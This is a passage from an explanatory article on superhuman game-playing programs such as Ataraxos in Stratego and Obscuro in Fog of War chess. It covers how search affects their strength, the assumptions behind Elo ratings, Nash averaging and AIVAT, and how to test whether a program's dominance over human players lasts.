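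Ataraxos also has a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per player. The belief network wasn't ready when the matches began, so the program played the first three series with only the move network, without search. Niemeijer then played another 50 games against the version with search, which provided the most useful comparison.

| Game | Search | Opponent | Ataraxos's wins–losses–draws |
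|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Yes | Niemeijer | 15–1–4 |
| Stratego | Yes | Players at the 2025 World Championship | 38–2–0 |
| Barrage | No | Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | 29–17–4 |
| Barrage | No | Sébastien Crot, ranked third | 36–12–2 |
| Barrage | No | Niemeijer, ranked first | 26–21–3 |
| Barrage | Yes | Niemeijer | 31–14–5 |

Niemeijer had an advantage in the second Barrage series because he had already seen 50 games from the version without search, which arranged its pieces using the same network and played in a similar way. Ataraxos's score against him still rose, from 55% without search to 67% with it. If search had made no difference, luck alone would produce a gain that large about one time in ten, so this is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that search made the program harder to beat.

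Even without search, the move network scored about 64% over 150 games of Barrage against three two-time world champions, all of whom knew it wouldn't adapt. Its 26–21 lead over Niemeijer was small enough to be luck.

### How much did search add?

Sokota and colleagues measured how much search helps in full Stratego by testing different settings against other programs. The move network alone takes about 0.004 seconds per move on one H100, a data-centre chip.

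| Setting | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200 short games of 10 moves | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000 short games of 40 moves, as in the match | 1.26 | 2218 |
| As in the match, but hidden pieces guessed without the belief network | 1.07 | 2148 |
| As in the match, but with *β* = 0 | 1.26 | 1733 |

The search used in the match added about 123 Elo points over the move network alone, which corresponds to an expected score of 67% against it. A search that took a fifth as long added 74 points. Replacing the belief network with guesses that ignore how the opponent has played removed over half the gain, although the margins of error for these two settings overlap slightly.

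The last row shows that search can also weaken a program. When *β* is zero, the program ignores the move network's probabilities and almost always picks the move with the highest estimated value. This made it 362 points weaker than the move network alone. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search used the move network to simulate the opponent and learned to exploit the network's quirks, which other opponents don't share. Brown and Sandholm found a similar problem in poker, where a simple form of search made one program much more exploitable.

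Search accounts for only part of Ataraxos's lead over people. Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. If search contributed 123 of them, the move network alone would have scored about 74%. This is a rough estimate because the match was short and a rating gain measured against programs may not carry over to people. Sokota and colleagues also warn that Elo describes Stratego poorly, since the game's randomness can compress the margins between players.

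The difference in strength between Ataraxos and DeepNash probably comes mostly from training. They never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works. Their scores at the world championships correspond to leads of about 130 Elo points for DeepNash and 510 for Ataraxos over the people they played. The gap between those leads is about three times what search added in the tests. But the two programs faced different opponents, and Ataraxos's 38–2 score gives only a rough idea of its lead.

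Ataraxos also learned much more efficiently than DeepNash, training on about 160 million games instead of 5.5 billion and costing less than $8,000 instead of an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million. The most important change was to start training with strong regularisation and large updates, then gradually reduce both. Reducing the regularisation too quickly made the program improve rapidly at first, but its play lost variety, and it then stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. This supports the idea that variety in self-play protects a program, whether or not it uses search.

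None of these tests measures Ataraxos's worst case, because the opposing programs weren't trained to beat it. Sokota and colleagues have released their Stratego code, so other researchers could train an exploiter against the move network with search switched off, then test whether turning search on stops the attack. This would measure the protection from search much more directly than the matches did.

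### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which relies on search far more than Ataraxos does. Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Players win by capturing the king, and they get no warning when their own king is under attack. Obscuro's only learned component is Stockfish 14's evaluation function, which was already trained to judge ordinary chess positions.

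The poker approach fails in this game because it has to include every position that the players can't jointly rule out. If White's information leaves two positions possible, Black might believe in one of them that a third is possible, in which White would have to consider a fourth, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two very different positions connected by nine such steps. The full set can contain 10¹⁸ positions, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player hold'em.

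Obscuro leaves out most of these positions. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them for each move. It adds these to the tree saved from its previous move and removes any position that both sides know the other side has ruled out. It then alternates between two tasks until its time runs out:

- It computes an approximate equilibrium of the current tree, using a variant of the regret method behind Cepheus.
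- It extends the tree where the current strategies lead. One side follows its current strategy while the other sometimes tries different moves, in case the tree has undervalued them. Stockfish scores each new position as if both players could see everything.

Finally, Obscuro picks at random from at most three of the most likely moves. It randomises only when it calculates that doing so is safe.

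Removing positions this way isn't always sound, since a position that Obscuro leaves out could affect the best move. Obscuro therefore isn't guaranteed to play an equilibrium of the whole game, even though it computes an equilibrium for each tree.

Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated 1450 to 2006 on Chess.com. Zhang and Sandholm excluded another 17 games because of disconnections or because opponents left early or were clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro then beat the top-ranked player, rated 2318, by 16 games to 4. They played ten games on each of two days, so the player had one night to study the first ten. The total doesn't show whether this preparation helped, but Zhang and Sandholm published all 20 games, so anyone could check. With so few games, Obscuro's long-run win rate against this player could be from about 56% to 94%.

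Obscuro's occasional losses aren't necessarily signs of a weakness. Early in the game, a queen can move to the edge of the board and attack the opponent's king without being seen. Obscuro usually guards against this but sometimes doesn't. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a player at an exact equilibrium should sometimes lose to someone who moves at random.

Obscuro also played against versions of itself with parts removed or changed. Among the changes to the search, removing the limit on randomness had the largest effect, and the full program scored 70% against that version. It scored 58% against a version that kept some of its earlier decisions fixed instead of recalculating them. Replacing Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of material and visible squares mattered even more, with the full program scoring 82%. But the version with the simple count still scored 55% against the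 previous best program, so the new search accounts for a good part of the improvement.

The randomness result shows the difference between average and worst-case strength. Obscuro's opponent in that test was another version of itself that hadn't studied its play. Choosing among fewer moves helps a program avoid weak ones but also makes it easier to predict, which could help a person who plays it for months.

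Thinking longer made Obscuro stronger, but doubling its time helped less once it already had half a second per move:

| Time per move | Score against the version with half the time | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 |
| 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

The gains from all eight doublings of thinking time, from 1/16 of a second to 16 seconds, add up to about 240 Elo points, almost the same as Obscuro's lead over the top-ranked player. A version that plays much faster might therefore be only about as strong as that player. This prediction is weak, because playing a person is very different from playing another copy with more time.

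Obscuro is good evidence that search can make a program superhuman when information is hidden, even with an evaluation function from a different game. The evidence that search protects such a program from human counter-strategy is much weaker, because only one top player had time to prepare against Obscuro, and only for a night. Nobody has published an attempt to train an exploiter against it. In Go, search made KataGo stronger on average, but the ring attack still worked against it.

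### Would this work outside games?

Sokota and colleagues conclude that their approach puts practical AI "within reach" for many strategic problems where people can build fast, accurate simulators. MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI* summarises a broader claim from an Ars Technica report, that Ataraxos could one day help people make real-world decisions involving hidden information.

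Ataraxos needs a fast simulator because training took 208 billion turns and each move in a match required about 40,000 simulated moves. The simulator also had to start from any position with any arrangement of hidden pieces, and to reveal the true arrangement so that the belief network could learn from it. In many real problems, such as negotiations, nobody can replay the situation thousands of times or find out afterwards what the other side was hiding.

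The simulator doesn't have to match the real game exactly. The online rules declare a Stratego game a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but the researchers trained Ataraxos with a limit of 100 because it learned better that way. This change was small and deliberate, but an unknown error in a simulator would be more dangerous, because the program might learn to rely on it.

The same approach also beat the best earlier programs in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, and set new records for two to five players in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. These results are good evidence that the approach works beyond two-player zero-sum games. But its partners in Hanabi were copies of itself, so the records don't show that it would cooperate well with people.

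A program needs more than accurate rules when the result depends on how other people behave. Ataraxos's simulator followed the rules of Stratego exactly, yet the version with *β* = 0 played badly because it relied too heavily on its model of the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play can partly make up for a poor opponent model by finding a strategy near equilibrium, which is safe against anyone. Most negotiations and markets aren't zero-sum, so a program would need a good model of what the other people want and how they are likely to act.

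The rules of a sealed-bid auction are simple enough to simulate exactly, and a computer could run millions of auctions a second. But the simulation would also need assumptions about how much each bidder values the item. If those assumptions were wrong, a program trained on them could bid badly in a real auction even though it had practised under the correct rules.

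## How well can a match or a ladder show that dominance will last?

Obscuro's 16–4 win over the top-ranked player and the Generals.io agent's two months in first place both measure average strength against particular opponents. Neither result shows what would happen if other people studied the program, or if the same people studied it for longer. How much we can infer about that depends on the assumptions behind the measure and on what the test let the humans do.

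### What an Elo rating assumes

If A has a rating of *a* and B has a rating of *b*, the Elo formula predicts that A's average score against B will be

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A 100-point lead predicts a score of 64%. A 400-point lead predicts 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. After each game, the system adjusts the rating:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted score)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and *K* is a constant that sets how fast ratings change.

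Under this formula, odds multiply. If A is a 10-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite against C, then A must be a 100-to-1 favourite against C. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if the odds multiply like this for every three players.

A match or a ladder doesn't show that dominance will last when strategies beat each other in a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors each win one pairing and lose one, so they all get the same Elo rating, and Elo predicts 50% for pairings whose results are certain. Elo can also be wrong without a cycle. For example, it might predict that A beats C at odds of 100 to 1 when the real odds are 20 to 1, even though the players still have a clear order. Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games mostly depart from Elo in this milder way.

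Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, including the partial versions of AlphaGo that formed a cycle with Zen. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the cycle's three pairings:

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with values only v AlphaGo with policy only | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy only v Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
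| Zen v AlphaGo with values only | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The extended version gives each player two more numbers, *x* and *y*, and adds *x*ₐ*y*ᵦ − *y*ₐ*x*ᵦ to A's advantage over B. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once. Some of the improvement in fit is automatic, because the extension adds 16 numbers for eight programs, which have only 28 pairings.

A ladder rating can also hide a counter-strategy because it averages results against all opponents. The Generals.io agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Suppose one opponent had found a perfect counter-strategy and won 20 out of 20 games against the agent, where a typical human would have won four. The agent's win rate would have dropped only from 82.5% to 81.1%, or about 16 Elo points.

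A new counter-strategy would show up in the rating sooner with a larger *K*, because a rating reflects roughly the last 400/*K* games. The agent played about 19 rated games a day, so its rating covered around two days with *K* = 10 and half a day with *K* = 40. But luck moves a rating a lot when it reflects so few games. The 25% chance that another player was at least as strong as the agent was calculated with *K* = 40. With *K* = 10, Straka and colleagues got 0.3%.

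### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed an alternative called Nash averaging. It converts each win rate in a table to log odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, so 99% becomes 4.6, 50% becomes 0 and 1% becomes −4.6. The method then treats the table as a zero-sum game in which two people each choose a player, and each person's payoff is their player's log odds against the other's. This game has a Nash equilibrium, which may mix several players. A player's Nash average is its average log odds against that mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly across players.

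Nash averaging is unaffected by duplicate players, which can distort ordinary averages. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three have average log-odds of 0. Adding an exact copy of C raises B's ordinary average to 1.15, because B now beats two players, and lowers A's to −1.15. Nash averaging splits C's weight between the two copies and still rates everyone at 0.

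Nash averaging can reveal a weakness like KataGo's, but only if the table includes a player who exploits it. In a table with only KataGo and Tony Wang, the novice who beat the ring exploiter, KataGo gets all the weight and Wang's rating is very low. If we add the exploiter, and it beats KataGo 97% of the time while KataGo beats Wang and Wang beats the exploiter 99% of the time, the equilibrium gives KataGo and the exploiter 36% each and Wang 27%. All three then have a Nash average of exactly 0, so the novice ties with KataGo. If we also add Pelrine, who can beat all of them, he gets all the weight and KataGo comes second.

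The rating therefore changes completely depending on which players are in the table, and nobody could have included the exploiter before someone trained it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its data. When they re-rated 20 players, mostly programs, on 54 Atari video games, the human player tied for first. They suspect that programs had looked superhuman because the usual set of games favoured the programs' strengths.

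Nash averaging also works only for two-player zero-sum games, so it can't rate six-player poker programs like Pluribus. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general rating that, like Nash averaging, doesn't change when duplicates are added.

### Taking luck out of poker results

In poker, even the average is hard to measure, as the dispute over Claudico's 80,000 hands showed. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that removes much of the luck. It uses the program's strategy and a rough estimate of what each situation is worth, but it doesn't need to know the human's strategy. It corrects the result of each hand in three ways:

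- It removes the luck of the cards. Suppose the program's position is worth 2 big blinds on average before the last shared card, and the card reduces this to −6. AIVAT adds 8 to the program's result.
- It removes the luck of the program's own random choices. Suppose the program bets 30% of the time, which is worth 1 big blind, and otherwise checks, which is worth 0. The average is 0.3, so AIVAT subtracts 0.7 when the program bets and adds 0.3 when it checks.
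- It averages over the hands that the program could have held. Suppose the program bluffs, the human calls and the program loses 10 big blinds. If the program would have played the same way twice as often with a winning hand, AIVAT replaces the loss with an average gain of 3.3. This is fair because the human couldn't see the program's cards and would have called either way.

AIVAT's corrections don't favour either player. In the betting example, it subtracts 0.7 in 30% of hands and adds 0.3 in the other 70%, which averages to zero. Bad estimates remove less luck, but the corrections still average to zero as long as nobody chooses the estimates after seeing the results.

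In a test on a million hands of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds per hand to 4. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a match using AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands. *DeepStack* reports an 85% reduction, which made it possible to estimate each professional's result from 3,000 hands. DeepStack had a statistically significant lead over ten of the 11 who finished. It also led the eleventh by an estimated 7 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals would consider sizable, but 3,000 hands weren't enough to rule out luck.

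AIVAT could also show whether people are learning to beat a program. A single day's results against Libratus were too noisy to show this. With AIVAT's standard deviation of 4 big blinds per hand, a 6,000-hand day would have a standard error of only about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. A day on which the professionals erased a lead like Libratus's 14.7 would then be distinguishable from noise.

The correction for luck can be abused, though. Pluribus lost chips overall in its experiment with five humans at the table, and only the correction showed that it was winning. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, took the 10,000 hands from that experiment and chose the correction's value estimates after the fact. One set of estimates made every player appear to win over 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's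 gain is another's loss. Other sets made Pluribus appear to win or lose overwhelmingly.

Kim and Sandholm conclude that researchers should decide which estimates to use before seeing any results. They also say the original Pluribus result was correct, although Sandholm helped build Pluribus. Outsiders can't fully check this from the hands alone, because the hands don't include Pluribus's action probabilities. Kim and Sandholm didn't have those probabilities either, so they could correct only for luck in the cards.

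### What 60 straight wins rule out

AlphaGo's Master version won all 60 of its online games against professionals. If its chance of losing each game had been *q*, its chance of winning all 60 would have been (1 − *q*)^60. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 4.9%, so we can be 95% confident that the loss rate was below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of games gives a quick estimate of this upper bound.

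This bound applies only to opponents who play as those professionals did. It treats the games as random draws from one pool, but games against a counter-strategy come from a different pool. A Go program could win thousands of games against ordinary opponents, which would put the bound far below 1%, and still lose 14 of 15 to someone who knew the ring attack. Significance tests have the same limit. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that two equal players would produce a result as lopsided as 16–4 only about 1.2% of the time, but this applies only to Obscuro's lead over one person on two days.

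To estimate how many people would find a weakness, we should count people instead of games. None of the four professionals found a lasting way to beat Libratus. Even if they had worked separately, that result would be compatible with up to 53% of similar professionals succeeding. But they shared their findings, so their work was closer to a single search, and one failed search is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. The 120,000 hands are strong evidence of Libratus's margin over these four people, but very weak evidence of how a different team would have done.

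### What the tests let people do

The table compares the main tests by how much opportunity they gave people to find a counter-strategy.

| Test | Games per person | What the humans could study | Did the program change? | Pay, teamwork and anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz v Kramnik, 2006 | 6 | Their own copy, for about six weeks | Limited changes to openings | One player |
| AlphaGo v Lee, 2016 | 5 | Games by an earlier, weaker version | Little time for changes | One player |
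| DeepStack, 2016 | 3,000 hands requested | Their own games, over up to four weeks | No overnight repairs | Prizes for the top three of 33 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 30,000 hands | Records of all hands, every night for 20 days | Repairs every night | Prize pool split by results; shared findings |
| OpenAI Five, public event, 2019 | 2 or 3 on average | Their own games, over four days | Possibly | Open to any team |
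| AlphaStar on the ladder, 2019 | Few | Almost nothing | No | Program played anonymously |
| Pelrine v JBXKata005 | 15 | The ring exploiter's games | No | Pelrine belonged to the team that built the exploiter |
| Obscuro v top-ranked player, 2024 | 20 | The first ten games, for one night | None reported | One player |
| Ataraxos v Niemeijer, 2025 | 20 | Earlier games, over three weeks | No, and he knew it | Extra pay for each win and draw |
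| Generals.io agent, 2026 | Up to 256 | Public replays, over two months | No | No prize; program used two accounts |

Players who know that a program is frozen have reason to test an idea several times, since whatever works should keep working. Opponents lose this advantage when the program plays anonymously. The Generals.io agent played under two account names, which may have had a similar effect because opponents could have thought they were facing two different players. Straka and colleagues used two accounts only to collect games faster.

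Pay can also discourage people. DeepStack's organisers recruited 33 professionals and offered the top three prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Anyone who fell behind early had little financial reason to continue, and 22 of the 33 didn't finish their 3,000 hands. Niemeijer offered the same $100 for every win, but that was a small sum for weeks of study.

Sharing findings helps a group find a weakness faster, but it makes it harder to estimate how many independent searches would succeed. A good test would include both people working alone and people working as a team.

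### How much a failed search proves

A few wins can show that a program has a weakness. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which puts the 95% lower bound on his win rate at about 72%. A single win, like Lee's in game four against AlphaGo, isn't enough because it doesn't show that the player can repeat it.

Failing to find a weakness proves much less, and how much it proves depends on how hard people looked. If a weakness exists and each serious attempt has a 5% chance of finding it, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. Someone who initially thought a weakness was 50% likely should still think it about 37% likely after those ten failures, and about 4% likely after 60.

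Nobody knows the chance that a given attempt will find a winning counter-strategy. That chance must have been tiny for the Go players who used KataGo for years without finding the ring attack, so their ordinary use was very weak evidence that its dominance would last. Failed attempts are useful evidence only when they come from people or programs with a realistic chance of success.

### Trained attackers and their budgets

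Other researchers can repeat the training of an exploiter, which is an advantage over human testers. But a trained exploiter is an imperfect substitute for human effort, because it can miss plans that a person would think of, and people can't always carry out the plans it finds.

A failed attack doesn't mean much unless the researchers report how much training or computing time they used, and the two measures can give very different comparisons. FAR AI lists 34.1 million training steps for the exploiter that made KataGo pass too early and 545 million for the ring exploiter, 16 times as many. The ring exploiter used about 109 times as much computing time. Each of its steps took more computation, largely because KataGo was searching more during that exploiter's training.

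A useful report would give the attacker's compute as a share of the compute used to train the program. It would also say whether the attacker started from scratch or from an earlier exploiter, whether it could run the program's network, how much each side searched, and how many training runs failed. Failed runs matter because an exploiter can stall for a long time before it succeeds, as the original ring exploiter did. If the researchers had stopped at 5% of KataGo's training compute, they might have concluded that KataGo was robust.

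### A test of lasting dominance

A study that measured persistence directly could work like this:

1. Freeze the program, including the amount of search per move, and tell the players that it won't change.
2. Recruit ten experts. Five work alone and five share everything they find. Pay them for their study time and for each win.
3. Give each expert a copy to practise against, and have each play 200 official games over several months.
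4. Have them also play a second program of similar strength that works differently.
5. Plot each expert's win rate against the number of games played and hours of study.
6. Train several exploiters with 1%, 10% and 100% of the compute used to train the program. Then let the experts study the exploiters' games and play another 100 games each.

Learning is hard to detect, so the number of games has to be large. If an expert's win rate rose from 20% in the first 100 games to 35% in the last 100, a standard test would detect the change about four times in five. In games with a lot of luck, a method that corrects for luck, like AIVAT, would help, provided the researchers fixed its estimates in advance.

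An expert who improves against both programs has probably become a better player, while one who improves only against the first has probably found a counter-strategy to it.

Anyone who thinks they have found a weakness should announce it and then play a new series. A player who normally wins 20% of games will win at least eight of 20 by luck about 3% of the time. If ten experts each tried five ideas, with 20 games per idea, we would expect one or two false discoveries.

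The match between Ataraxos and Niemeijer comes closest to the human part of this design. Sokota and colleagues chose 20 games partly to give him a chance to find and exploit weaknesses. But he was the only expert, 20 games are too few to show learning, and nobody trained an attacker. His 100 games of Barrage can't show whether he was improving either, because Ataraxos started using search halfway through.

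The Generals.io study has the longest record of one expert against an unchanged program, at 256 games, but the expert, Mithraaaa, was not paid and the study did not include an attacker. Libratus faced the same paid experts every day for 20 days, but it changed overnight. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues studied the attacker's side most fully, reporting their exploiters' compute and then having Pelrine learn the attacks. Tseng and colleagues also counted how many attempts Pelrine needed, which is a simple measure of how win rate changes with experience. But Pelrine was a member of both teams, and one person's results can't show how quickly experts in general would learn.

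The full test would take the least time in Generals.io. The agent's self-play games last about 730 turns on average, or six minutes at normal speed, so 200 games would take an expert about 20 hours. 200 games of Stratego would take 30 weeks at the pace of Niemeijer's match.
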